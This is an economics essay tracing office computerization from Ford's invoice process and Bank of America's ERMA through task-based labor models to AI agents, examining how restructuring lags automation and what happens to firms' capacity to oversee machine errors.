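# From automated tasks to reorganized firms: what the history of computerization suggests about AI agents and human oversight

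## Tasks, jobs and the people who check the work

Computerization is the transfer of work from people to computers. Offices have been computerizing since the 1950s, and economists, sociologists and management researchers have studied which jobs inside these organizations disappeared, which changed, and who was left to notice mistakes. AI agents, programs that can carry out long stretches of office work with little supervision, raise the same questions.

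The job of an accounts payable clerk at Ford in the early 1980s consisted of four tasks. The clerk compared the purchase order, the receiving dock's slip and the supplier's invoice, and paid the supplier if they matched. If they did not, the clerk looked into why, and in the meantime held back the payment and produced the paperwork for the delay. Hammer's *Reengineering Work* (1990) reports that the department had more than 500 people in North America, who spent most of their time on mismatches.

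A *task* is a unit of work that an employer can give to a person or a machine, such as comparing those three documents. A *job* is the bundle of tasks that an employer assigns to one worker. If Ford buys a computer that only compares the documents, the clerk has three tasks left, and Ford decides what happens to them.

Ford could keep the clerks' jobs as they were and employ somewhat fewer clerks. Its managers at first had something like this in mind, expecting new computers and tidier procedures to cut the headcount by about 20%. Ford could also have a few specialists do all the investigating and someone else do all the paying. That would be *role redesign*, a change in which tasks go into which jobs. Or it could go beyond single jobs and change departments, management layers, reporting lines or who may make particular decisions, which is *organizational restructuring*.

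Ford restructured the process and asked suppliers to stop sending invoices. The purchasing department entered each order in a shared database, and a clerk on the receiving dock checked every delivery against it and either accepted the goods or sent them back. The computer then matched three data items, instead of the 14 that the accounting department had matched, and prepared the check. In effect, the decision that Ford owed a supplier money was now made on the loading dock instead of in an office. Hammer reports a 75% cut in headcount wherever Ford had installed the new process. He ran a consulting firm and was arguing for this kind of redesign, so the figure is better read as the result of a showcase project than as what a typical company could expect.

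Other employers that bought new machines had different results. *Upstairs, Downstairs* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2002) describes a large bank that installed the same check-imaging system in two departments. Managers split the remaining work into narrower jobs in one department and combined it into broader jobs in the other. *Beyond Computation* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt) retells the case of "MacroMed" (a pseudonym), a medical products manufacturer that bought flexible computer-controlled equipment to make a wider variety of products. The company also formally redesigned the jobs, dropping piece rates and letting workers schedule the machines. But the workers had learned on the old equipment that productivity meant never stopping for a changeover, and in good faith they kept working that way until the new machines ran much like the old ones. Management eventually started again at a new site with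 young, hand-picked employees.

The *redesign lag* is the time between a task's first automation in actual use and the role redesign or restructuring that follows. It is awkward to measure because, as MacroMed shows, the organization chart can change years before the work does.

### Computers in the office since the 1950s

Banks were early to automate. In 1950 an experienced Bank of America bookkeeper could post about 245 accounts an hour, the bank was adding 23,000 checking accounts a month, and branches had to close by 2 p.m. to finish the day's entries. The bank hired the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) to design a machine. According to SRI's *Banking automation*, the engineers first pointed out that checks were blank forms anybody could use and that the bank filed accounts alphabetically, so each new customer meant reshuffling the list. The bank agreed to number its accounts and print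 the numbers on the checks, and SRI devised a magnetic ink that both people and machines could read. The bank could then combine bookkeeping with "proofing" (verifying that a deposit adds up), which had been a separate process.

Spicer (2023), in *ERMA Can Do It!*, dates the delivery of the first production ERMA machine to September 1959. By 1966, twelve regional centers were processing more than 750 million checks a year for all but 21 of Bank of America's 900 branches. Pantelidou, in *ERMA*, counts 2,500 bookkeepers, mostly women, whom the system replaced. The redesign lag is measured here from 1959, when the machine went into use, rather than from 1950 or the prototype's unveiling in 1955. By that measure, Bank of America moved its check bookkeeping out of nearly all its branches within seven years. The system's design helps explain this speed, since one machine could serve many branches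 and the bank did not need one in each.

Large central computers, or mainframes, spread through other businesses during the 1970s, and personal computers put processing power on individual desks in the 1980s. The US Census Bureau asked workers whether they used a computer on the job. *Access Denied* (Kominski and Newburger, 1999) reports that the share who did rose from 24.6% in 1984 to 36.8% in 1989, 45.8% in 1993 and 49.8% in 1997.

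In the 1990s companies linked these machines into networks and bought enterprise systems, software packages that run finance, purchasing, production and sales from one shared database. *Putting the Enterprise into the Enterprise System* (Davenport, 1998) reports that sales at the largest vendor, SAP, rose from under $500 million in 1992 to about $3.3 billion in 1997. Of all these technologies, enterprise systems came closest to dictating how a company organized itself. Earlier buyers had decided how they wanted to work and then chosen or rewritten software to match. Enterprise systems were too complex to alter much, so companies often had to change how they worked instead. Even so, companies could use the systems to reorganize in opposite directions. One semiconductor executive told Davenport that SAP would serve as "a battering ram" against the firm's autonomous culture, while other companies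 wanted the same kind of software to break down their hierarchies.

### What an AI agent does differently

Business software in these decades mostly followed rules that a programmer had written beforehand. According to Autor, Levy and Murnane, a computer could do a task only if somebody could state it fully as a series of if-then-do commands. The program usually could not handle a case that the programmer had not foreseen, so a person took over. Ford's computer could match a part number, but a person had to ask the supplier why a number was wrong.

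An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps with little human input. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, describes how they work. An agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to text. Developers connect the model to tools, which are functions that fetch something (read an email) or change something (make a bank transfer). The user types a request in ordinary language, and a control program passes it to the model along with a record of every step so far. Since nobody has written the sequence of steps in advance, the model outputs either the next tool call or a signal that the task is complete. If it outputs a tool call, the control program runs it, adds the result to the record, and calls the model again with the updated record.

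*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper about smaller companies, compares agent-based workflows with robotic process automation, older software that repeats pre-defined steps on screens and systems that rarely change. An agent-based workflow can take in a request, retrieve evidence, compare it with company records, draft a reply, ask for approval and document the outcome. These steps cover all four of the Ford clerk's tasks, including investigating.

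The term "agent" has no settled definition. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) notes that some authors require an agent to have tools, some require planning, and some apply the word to any component that answers a prompt. The definition that requires tools matters for the history of work, because a component without tools cannot carry out a task such as paying a supplier.

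Agents also differ greatly. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) distinguishes an agent's action space (what its tools let it do), its goal complexity (how well it can break a large aim into steps and keep going) and its autonomy (how far it works without further prompting). By then, the best research agents were planning and carrying out extended projects. Autonomy depends on how someone configures the system. One company can have an agent ask before every payment while another lets the same agent pay without asking, so managers have as much to decide here as they did with check imaging.

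### Oversight capacity

If an agent does all four of the clerk's tasks, the clerk may still have to do *verification*, which is a person's check that work is correct before anyone relies on it. The value of that check depends on the organization's *oversight capacity*, its ability to detect and correct machine errors. This requires people with the skill, time, information and authority to do so. A firm can lose any one of these while keeping the others.

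A clerk who has never done the work lacks the skill to check it. Someone hired after the agent arrived might have enough time, the complete file and the right to block a payment, but not know that a supplier's sudden change of bank details is a warning sign. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that generative models build and test, requires reviewers to be able to do the task without help and to stay in practice by doing it on a schedule. It also proposes testing reviewers by planting errors in the work and counting how many they catch without help.

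An experienced clerk would pass that test but could not properly review 500 payments before noon. The same paper recommends that firms compare the typical review time with the time available. If a competent reviewer would need longer, it concludes that the action does not belong in an approval queue.

Even a skilled reviewer with enough time can lack the information needed to check the work. An approval screen may show a supplier, an amount and a green tick, while the receiving slip is in a system the clerk cannot open. This also happened in paper offices. At the bank that Autor, Levy and Murnane studied, three clerks could each be handling a different problem with the same check, and none of them saw the whole case.

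The clerk who compared signatures on that bank's large checks had little authority. A clerk who found a mismatch could only file a form, and the check might pass through three or four levels before it reached someone who could decide. A clerk who sees an agent paying the wrong supplier and can only open a support ticket is in the same position, though the money moves faster. Both bank examples predate the imaging system. Oversight was sometimes poor in the paper office too, so any claim that computers weakened it needs a baseline.

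Other frameworks list different conditions for oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists authority, skills, a correct understanding of the situation and willingness, and treats time and effort as part of whether an intervention is feasible. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) summarizes the account of Sterz and colleagues, who require the power to influence the system, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The four-part definition omits attention and motive, so a clerk who meets all four conditions can still approve everything without checking it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* offers a blunt test for this, by which an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its work.

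The law has begun to cover some of this. *Article 26* of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support. That sentence does not mention time or information, though "support" may cover them.

### Two questions for the historical record

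How long does restructuring lag the automation of tasks? And what happens to oversight capacity in the meantime?

It is not obvious whether a long lag before firms reorganize protects oversight or erodes it. The clerks who compared invoices by hand are still there and know what a bad one looks like. But their job descriptions date from the old process and allow no time for checking a machine, and the people who replace them will never have compared invoices themselves. Fast restructuring can also weaken oversight, or it can reduce the need for it. Ford got rid of most of the people who understood mismatches, but it also prevented most mismatches by having the dock clerk refuse wrong deliveries at the door.

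Researchers have studied these questions with several kinds of evidence, and much of their disagreement comes from differences in what each kind can show.

The Census Bureau's figures on computers at work come from a survey of about 50,000 households. They show how common computers were and in which occupations, but not how computers changed the jobs. A typist who swapped a typewriter for a word processor and a clerk whose whole department had been reorganized around computers would both have said they used a computer at work.

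A *firm panel* follows the same companies over several years, so a researcher can compare each firm with its own past. This helps because firms that buy a lot of computers are unusual in other ways. When Brynjolfsson and Hitt controlled for whatever was constant about each firm, the estimated contribution of computers to output dropped by about half, which suggests that slow-changing traits, such as how a firm organizes work, had accounted for much of the original estimate. Hitt, Wu and Zhou (2002) assembled a panel on enterprise systems because most earlier evidence came from case studies and the trade press. Panels are less good at establishing cause. Brynjolfsson and Hitt cite research showing that factories that adopted advanced manufacturing technology were more productive than others, but had commonly been so before they adopted it.

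In a *natural experiment*, something outside firms' control determines which of them get a technology and when. Suppose one state ordered every company to accept electronic invoices from a fixed date and its neighbor did not. Researchers could then compare clerks' jobs in the two states without worrying that only ambitious firms had adopted the system. Such events are rare, and the results hold for the kind of firm affected. For example, a company ordered to adopt a technology may redesign its work less than one that chooses to adopt it.

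A *case study* examines one organization from the inside. Autor, Levy and Murnane spent 15 months studying their bank, conducted 25 interviews, watched each department at work for about ten hours and obtained the bank's records on productivity and wages. One bank cannot show what most banks did, and this one may be unusual because it agreed to be studied. But researchers can use interviews to separate the effect of a new machine from the effect of a reorganization that happened around the same time, which tend to be hard to tell apart in company accounts. Most of the evidence on oversight capacity also has to come from interviews. The accounts would show what the signature clerk earned and what the imaging system cost, but not how many levels of staff a doubtful check had to go through.

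## Models that treat production as a set of tasks

Autor, Levy and Murnane, the three economists who studied the bank's check imaging, also developed a general theory of which tasks computers take over and tested it on the whole US workforce in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). Other researchers had already found that industries and firms with more computers employed more college graduates, and many concluded that new technology favors skill. Autor, Levy and Murnane thought this conclusion described the correlation without explaining it, so they looked for the cause in what computers do.

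### Routine tasks

Autor and colleagues call a task *routine* if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. The definition does not depend on how dull or easy the task is. Watching the temperature of a steel finishing line is routine. Driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal check are non-routine, although most adults do both without much thought. In 2003 programmers could not write out the rules for either task, and drivers and bank clerks could not have stated them. Autor and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell."

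They hypothesize that computers replace people in routine tasks and make them more productive in non-routine ones, such as solving problems or managing others. For example, a lawyer does better research with a thorough computerized bibliographic search.

The core of their model is one formula:

output = (routine labor + computers)^(1 − β) × (non-routine labor)^β

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much non-routine work matters. The formula adds routine labor and computers because either can replace the other. It multiplies the sum by non-routine labor because an hour of non-routine work produces more when there is more routine work to go with it.

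When computers get cheaper in the model, the wage for a unit of routine work falls with their price, because nobody will pay a person more for the work than a computer would cost. Non-routine work becomes better paid by comparison, and people who earned about the same at either kind switch to it. The economy ends up using more routine work than before, but computers supply all of the increase and fewer people do routine work.

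To test this, Autor and colleagues used the best available record of what people did at work, the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. Examiners for this US Department of Labor handbook visited workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 scales. Autor and colleagues picked five of these ratings to stand for different kinds of task. For routine office work, for example, they used a rating of how much a job required meeting set limits, tolerances or standards. They attached the ratings to census and household survey records from 1960 to 1998 and expressed each one as a percentile of its 1960 distribution, so the average worker in 1960 scored 50.

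Between 1970 and 1998, the average worker's job score fell 8.7 points for routine cognitive tasks and 4.3 for routine manual tasks. It rose 6.8 points for analytic tasks and 11.5 for interactive tasks, such as directing and planning other people's work. Routine work was still growing in the 1960s.

Industries with more routine work in 1960 also computerized more, as the model predicts. On average, an industry whose routine share was 10 percentage points higher in 1960 had computer use about 13 points higher by 1997, though the 1960 share explained only a tenth of the variation among 140 industries. In the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, the industries that computerized fastest generally also moved away from routine tasks fastest. Autor and colleagues found no such pattern in the 1960s, which makes it less likely that these industries had already been moving away from routine tasks for some other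 reason.

Jobs also changed while keeping their names. Comparing the 1977 and 1991 editions of the dictionary, Autor and colleagues found that occupations where computer use spread quickly lost routine cognitive work and gained non-routine work. They found no clear effect on routine manual work. In their example, the Department of Labor described secretaries in 1976 as typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers. By 2000 it described secretaries who trained new staff and did research on the internet, and it attributed the change to "office automation and organizational restructuring". A rating that changes between editions therefore reflects both the computer and how managers then changed the job, and the data can't separate the two effects.

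Autor and colleagues estimate that task shifts explain 60% of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that comes from task changes within occupations that kept their names. Task shifts associated with computers explain 20 to 25% when only movement between occupations is counted. They call the calculation illustrative because it treats computers as the cause of the task shifts, whereas in their model firms choose both together. The results also depend somewhat on the choice of ratings. With a broader mix of ratings for routine cognitive work, the link to computers was statistically significant only in the 1990s.

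### People on one side of a threshold, machines on the other

In that model, people keep doing the non-routine tasks however cheap computers become. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) allow the boundary between human and machine tasks to move and new tasks to appear.

Making a shirt involves many tasks, from spinning and dyeing to accounting and marketing. The model places these tasks on a line in order of people's advantage over machines, with the tasks that suit machines best on the left. The line runs from N − 1 to N, so its length is always 1. Machines can do every task to the left of a threshold, I, and the model assumes that they do so more cheaply than people, so firms use them there. Only people can do the tasks to the right.

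Automation moves I to the right. A new task that suits people, such as a new kind of market research, moves N to the right. Since the line has a fixed length, an old task then drops off the left end. Acemoglu and Restrepo fixed the length to simplify the exposition and note that nothing major changes if the line starts at 0 instead.

The *labor share* is the part of the value of output that goes to workers as pay. In the simplest case, where each task takes a fixed slice of total spending, it equals the length of the stretch that people do:

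labor share = N − I

The wage bill, meaning everything employers pay for labor, is output times the labor share.

Suppose N is 1, I is 0.40, and the economy produces goods worth $100 billion. The labor share is 0.60, so workers get $60 billion. If I then rises to 0.45, the labor share falls to 0.55, and the wage bill would drop to $55 billion if output stayed the same. This drop is the *displacement effect*. But firms automated those tasks to save money, and cheaper production expands output, which raises the demand for labor in the tasks that people still do. This is the *productivity effect*. To bring the wage bill back to $60 billion, output has to rise about 9%, to roughly $109 billion (60 / 0.55).

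Whether output rises that much depends on how much cheaper the machines are. In the simplest case, with total capital fixed, output grows by roughly the share of tasks newly automated times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the old cost to the new cost. If machines do the work at half the cost, output grows by about 3.5% (0.05 × 0.69). The wage bill then falls to about $57 billion, even though output has risen. For output to rise by the full 9%, machines would have to do the work for less than 18% of the old cost.

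Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for automation that saves firms little. These machines are just good enough for firms to replace people with them, so workers lose tasks while output hardly grows. For example, automated customer service displaced human representatives, and most people think it is worse. In this model, a highly productive machine can be better for the wage bill than a mediocre one. Firms also save more by automating where workers are scarce and well paid. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest this might explain why automation appears to have had better effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where the workforce is aging quickly, than in the United States.

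The result depends heavily on the assumption that the amount of capital is fixed. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, note that if the supply of capital can expand freely, average wages generally rise when firms adopt new technology. So-so automation therefore threatens average pay mainly while capital is slow to expand, though particular groups of workers can lose either way.

New tasks push the labor share back up. If N moves from 1 to 1.05 after the automation above, people again do 0.60 of the work. This *reinstatement effect* can happen in a different sector from the displacement. Between about 1850 and 1870, as American farms adopted horse-powered reapers and harvesters, the labor share in agriculture fell from 33% to 17%. Over the same decades, activity shifted from farming to industry, which paid workers a larger share of its income. The labor share within industry also rose,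 from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890, as factories and offices created new kinds of jobs. Overall demand for labor in the country rose.

### Estimates for the United States

Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry accounts to measure these effects in the decades after the Second World War. For each industry, they calculated how much the labor share would have changed because of wages and the cost of capital alone, and attributed the rest of the change to shifts in which tasks labor and capital perform. They counted any fall in the labor share beyond what these prices could explain as displacement, and any rise beyond it as reinstatement.

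| Yearly contribution to the US wage bill per person | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Actual growth of the wage bill per person | +2.5% | +1.33% |

Shifts between industries, and between capital and labor as their prices changed, account for the small differences. There was plenty of automation in the first four decades, but new tasks offset almost all of its effect on labor demand. In the next three decades, displacement sped up and reinstatement slowed down, and the shift in tasks reduced labor demand by about 10% in total. In manufacturing, displacement alone reduced labor demand by 1.1% a year.

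Growth in the wage bill slowed by 1.17 percentage points a year between the two periods, and weaker productivity growth accounts for 0.86 points of that slowdown. On these numbers, the shift in tasks explains less of the slowdown than productivity does. Acemoglu and Restrepo would answer that the two are connected, because productivity growth should be weak in an economy that concentrates on so-so automation and neglects new tasks.

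These figures come from a residual rather than a count of tasks, so they can include other things that move the labor share. Acemoglu and Restrepo concede that the residual would pick up changes in employers' power to hold down wages, or in how far firms can raise prices above costs. As a check, they compared it with outside measures for 1987 to 2017. Industries with more robots or more routine jobs had shifted further against labor, and industries with more new job titles had shifted toward it. These correlations support the direction of the estimated effects more than their size. Offshoring was also correlated with the residual, but controlling for it did not change the link with automation.

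More direct evidence of new work comes from the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, which reports that 18% of US workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs that did not exist before 1970.

The 2019 model has one kind of worker, so it cannot show which workers lose from automation. In 2022 Acemoglu and Restrepo published a version in which many groups of workers compete for tasks. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) build on that version with new estimates in *Tasks at work*. They divide Americans into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race and whether they were born in the US, and compare 1980 with 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups and its hours of work per person fell by 8.2%. When a group gained 10% more new tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5% and its hours by 26%. Automation and new tasks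 together account for 67% to 84% of the change in wages between groups.

A 12% relative loss is compatible with no loss in dollars if everyone else's pay rose by about 14%. A comparison between groups cannot show how much automation raised pay for all groups. It also leaves out what Acemoglu and colleagues call ripple effects, in which people who lose their tasks compete for other people's tasks and push down wages for those tasks. The researchers estimate both effects with a fuller model of the economy, which requires further assumptions about how easily one group can replace another.

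### Expert and inexpert tasks

In the models so far, only the number of tasks matters. Autor and Thompson argue that it also matters which tasks a job loses, and compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Both did a lot of routine work in 1980, and computers took over much of it. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, which takes training. Inventory clerks lost some of their more skilled work, such as checking stock against specifications and computing prices, and kept the counting, stocking and weighing.

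In Autor and Thompson's model, a worker must be able to do every task in a job that machines have not taken over, so only people who can do the hardest remaining task qualify. If machines take over the easy tasks, the job becomes harder to enter, so employment falls and pay rises. Automating the hard tasks lets more people qualify, which raises employment and lowers pay.

The number of bookkeepers and accounting and auditing clerks fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the accounting clerks may instead have become so productive that employers ran out of bookkeeping for them to do.

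They also tested the idea on 303 occupations. To find out which tasks had disappeared, they compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018, using software that places descriptions with similar meanings close together. They measured expertise by how rare the words in a task description are in ordinary English and how closely those words belong to one field. This measure predicts which occupations pay more. Occupations that lost inexpert tasks tended to rise in pay and shrink in employment, while those that lost expert tasks tended to fall in pay and grow in employment. Apart from this effect of expertise, employment fell in occupations with a net loss of tasks and rose in those with a net gain.

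The model predicts that at Ford, a computer that only matches documents would leave fewer, better-paid clerks to investigate mismatches. An AI agent that also investigated them would leave a job that many more people could do. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) draw the same distinction for AI in general, and expect AI to raise the barriers to some occupations and lower them for others.

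### Order, jobs, managers and time

Autor and Thompson's model includes jobs but takes the bundles of tasks that make them up as given. They think it self-evident that some tasks belong together, and mention travel receipts, which are hard to hand over because only the traveler knows what each expense was for. The basic Acemoglu and Restrepo model has tasks but no jobs. Output depends on how much of each task gets done, in any order, and nobody hands work to a colleague. At Ford, however, a clerk had to compare the documents before investigating a mismatch. Other economists have built models in which tasks are linked. The basic model also has no obvious place on its line of tasks for what Ford eventually did, which was to get rid of the invoice.

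The basic model also has no managers. If the imaging system took over the same tasks in both of the bank's departments, the threshold moved by the same amount in each, and the departments are identical in the model no matter how their managers divided the remaining work.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also leave out the time firms take to redesign work, because they assume that firms use machines for every task machines can do and adopt all new tasks immediately. The statistical work does not measure this delay either, because a comparison of 1977 with 2018 cannot show whether a job changed in 1979 or in 2015.

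Machines in these models also make no mistakes that a person has to catch. In Autor and Thompson's model, once a machine takes over a task, nobody in the economy needs the expertise for it. But a job that includes checking the machine should still require that expertise, even if automation seemed to open the job to everybody. An employer that hires and pays as the model predicts will save money on wages but lose some of its ability to oversee the machine, and that loss will not appear in the wage data.

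Acemoglu and Restrepo kept their model simple because they wanted to explain the demand for labor in a whole economy with statistics that already exist for every industry. They assume that firms adopt everything at once, so the division of tasks depends only on I and N, and an economist can infer it from labor shares. They accept that the assumption can fail, for example after a very large change in the supply of capital or labor, but expect the resulting error to be small compared with the gains in productivity. Autor and colleagues chose their formula because it was easy to work with. They say in a footnote that they leave out changes in how firms organize production, and argue that such changes reinforce the shift away from routine tasks. The bank they studied does not fit that argument well, because the jobs in one of its departments became narrower.

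## Models of how tasks become jobs and hierarchies

A firm in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model can decide about each task separately. MacroMed could not, because its flexible machines were worth the money only if workers switched them between products. Economists call two changes *complementary* when each is more profitable if the firm also makes the other.

In 1990, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts built a theory of modern manufacturing around complementarity, meaning that one change makes another more profitable. Suppose a factory's managers are considering flexible machines and short production runs. The machines alone would lose $2 million a year, because workers would keep making long batches on expensive equipment. Short runs alone would lose $1 million, because the old machines take hours to reset. Together the two changes would earn $4 million. Managers who tried one change at a time would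 reject both, even if they measured each trial perfectly.

Milgrom and Roberts concluded that when flexible equipment and computing get cheaper, a firm may change its machines, batch sizes, inventories and delivery times more or less together. It can therefore make sense for a firm to wait a long time, until the whole set of changes is profitable, and then reorganize all at once.

Learning can link tasks in a similar way. Trammell (2026), in *Workflows and Automation*, considers clusters of tasks in which doing one makes a person better at the others. Automating the first few tasks adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more, because workers no longer need the practice. A Ford clerk, for example, might sensibly keep comparing documents by hand because it helped with investigating mismatches,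 then stop doing both once a machine could investigate.

### Workers, managers and hard problems

Complementarity does not explain who should report to whom. Luis Garicano proposed an answer in 2000, and *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) reviews it along with the work that followed from it. In Garicano's model, a worker meets one problem per period and produces something only if she can solve it. Learning solutions costs money, so a worker on her own learns to solve the most common problems and stops where the next one is too rare to be worth the cost.

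In a team, a worker can ask for help with problems she can't solve. Each question takes some of the helper's time, even if the helper doesn't know the answer. Garicano shows that the best arrangement then has some people who only produce and others who only help. The producers learn the common problems, the helpers learn the rare ones, and nobody learns what people in another layer already know.

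The proof supposes that the workers know how to solve a rare problem and their manager knows how to solve a common one. If they swap this knowledge, the firm spends the same on learning and can solve the same problems as before, but the workers get stuck less often and interrupt the manager less. The result is management by exception, in which routine matters never reach the manager.

The number of people who report directly to one manager, the *span of control*, depends on how fast their questions fill the manager's time:

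span of control = 1 / (time per question × share of problems passed up)

Suppose each worker faces one problem a day and passes half of their problems to a manager, who needs a quarter of a day to answer each one. Eight workers then ask four questions a day, which is all the manager has time for. If the workers learn enough to pass on only a quarter of their problems, the manager can lead 16 of them and still answer four questions a day.

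Technology can change either number in the formula. A searchable database makes learning easier, so workers learn more, pass up fewer problems and make more decisions themselves. Telephones and email make questions quicker to handle, so workers have less reason to learn and managers make more of the decisions. If email halved the time per question to an eighth of a day and workers responded by passing up 80% of their problems, the span would be 10.

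Making knowledge easier to acquire could widen a manager's span from 8 to 16, and making communication easier could widen it from 8 to 10. But workers settle three quarters of the problems in the first firm and a fifth in the second. A flatter organization chart does not show who makes the decisions, so economists who tested the theory on real firms had to measure that as well as the shape of the hierarchy.

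In Garicano's model, everyone knows when they can't solve a problem. Workers either solve a problem or pass it up to a manager, and they never mistake a wrong answer for a right one, so managers have no reason to check finished work.

### AI inside the hierarchy

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) add AI agents to this hierarchy. Each person has a knowledge score between 0 and 1, and someone who scores 0.8 can solve 80% of problems. All AI agents have the same score, and firms can rent so many that only human time is scarce. Autonomous agents can do the work or answer questions, while non-autonomous agents can only answer questions.

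If autonomous agents are about as knowledgeable as the people who used to do routine work, firms give the agents routine work, and the most knowledgeable people switch to helping them. The least knowledgeable people lose because they now compete with agents and the best human helpers are helping the agents instead. Some former routine workers become helpers. If the agents are as knowledgeable as the former helpers, workers take their questions to AI, and some of the former helpers move to routine work.

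In Ide and Talamàs's model, autonomous agents mainly benefit the most knowledgeable people, while agents that only advise mainly benefit the least knowledgeable. Total output is higher with autonomous agents, so Ide and Talamàs see a trade-off for any government considering limits on AI autonomy.

The same span formula applies to AI agents. If answering a question still takes the supervisor a quarter of a day, one person can supervise 20 agents that solve 80% of their problems, or 80 agents that solve 95%. The supervisor answers four questions a day in both cases, but sees a fifth of the work with the weaker agents and a twentieth with the better ones. Seeing less of the work does no harm in the model, because the agents pass every problem they cannot solve to the supervisor.

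Actual AI systems often give wrong answers that look right. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adds such errors to Garicano's model, along with the time people spend finding and fixing them. It assumes that a person can check AI only on problems she could have solved herself. In the model, a firm that has AI do its workers' tasks hires fewer but more knowledgeable workers, because they have to judge the output and avoid sending the experts too many doubtful cases. The firm can hire less knowledgeable workers if AI assists them instead of doing their tasks. It can also do so if AI helps or partly replaces the experts, because workers can then get help more easily.

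In all these arrangements, the span of control first narrows and then widens as AI improves. When AI does the workers' tasks, early versions reduce the number of workers but leave the experts about as busy, so each expert supports fewer workers. Later, the more knowledgeable workers send up fewer questions, so each expert can support more of them. Xu and colleagues warn that firms that flatten their hierarchies early may run short of experts when they most need people to catch errors.

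The span may also have an upper limit. In Farach (2026), *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, AI reduces the time a manager spends on each worker, but only down to a floor, because some decisions still need a person. For example, AI can draft a newsroom's routine briefs, but an editor has to decide whether to run a contested story. If each worker takes up an eighth of a manager's time today and the floor is a fortieth, AI can raise the span from 8 to at most 40. With no floor, the span would grow without limit. Farach assumes the floors rather than measuring them, so the paper gives no estimate of the limit in any real firm.

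### Chains of AI steps

The problems in these hierarchies arrive one at a time and are unrelated. Much office work, however, is a sequence, and *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) builds its model around such sequences. Its smallest unit of work is a *step*, which most economists would call a task. The firm has to complete every step to produce anything. In one example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it.

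The firm can have a person do a step by hand, have AI do it and a person check the result, or have AI do it and pass the output unchecked to the next AI step. Demirer and colleagues call a run of AI steps that ends in one human check an *AI chain*. The data scientist could ask for a report, let the AI fetch the data and build the analysis, and check only the report.

If AI gets a step right with probability q, and the person sends it back to try again after every failure, the step takes the checking time divided by q on average. In a chain the person checks only the last step, but an attempt succeeds only if every step in it is right:

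expected time for a three-step chain = time to check the last step / (q₁ × q₂ × q₃)

Suppose an AI agent compares Ford's documents, looks into a mismatch and prepares the payment. It gets each step right 90% of the time, and each check takes the clerk 10 minutes. If the clerk checks every step, each payment takes about 33 minutes of the clerk's time (3 × 10 / 0.9). If the clerk checks only at the end, it takes about 14 minutes (10 / 0.729). The agent has to start over after 27% of attempts, but each attempt needs only one check. Checking only at the end saves the clerk time as long as the agent gets each step right more than about 58% of the time.

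A clerk who checked every step would see the receiving slip and then the agent's explanation of why the quantities differed. If the clerk checked only the last step, they would see just a proposed payment, which may look normal even if the agent misread the slip and then found a plausible reason for the difference.

This cannot happen in the model, because the final check catches every error in the chain and takes no longer than checking the last step alone. Demirer and colleagues note that their argument still holds if longer chains take somewhat longer to check, but they keep the assumption that checks catch every error. Suppose instead that the clerk notices 80% of errors at any check. About 6% of approved payments would then contain an error with three checks and about 7% with one, so chaining would do little harm. But if the clerk at the end of the chain cannot see the evidence and so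 notices only half of the errors, the figure is about 16%. In this example, the harm comes mostly from the missing information and hardly at all from having fewer checks.

A chain can even absorb a step that people do better. One of the paper's examples has these three steps:

| | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Step 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
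| Step 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is considered separately, the best plan is for a person to do steps 1 and 2 by hand and check the AI's work on step 3, which takes 35.4 units of time. Having AI do all three steps with a check after each would take 42.4, but having it do them as a single chain with one check at the end takes 15.6. The firm gives step 2 to AI even though AI fails at it most of the time, because a person doing that step would break the chain and also have to do or check step 1. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, where a threshold divides a line of tasks between people and machines, step 2 would fall on the human side.

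The order of the steps therefore also matters. Demirer and colleagues give an example with four steps, two that suit AI fairly well and two that do not. If the two kinds alternate, the firm does everything by hand, which takes 28 units of time. If the two AI-friendly steps are consecutive, the firm chains them and needs about 24. A measure based on the share of a job's tasks that AI could do would not distinguish the two cases.

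### Sudden reorganization and ambiguous jobs

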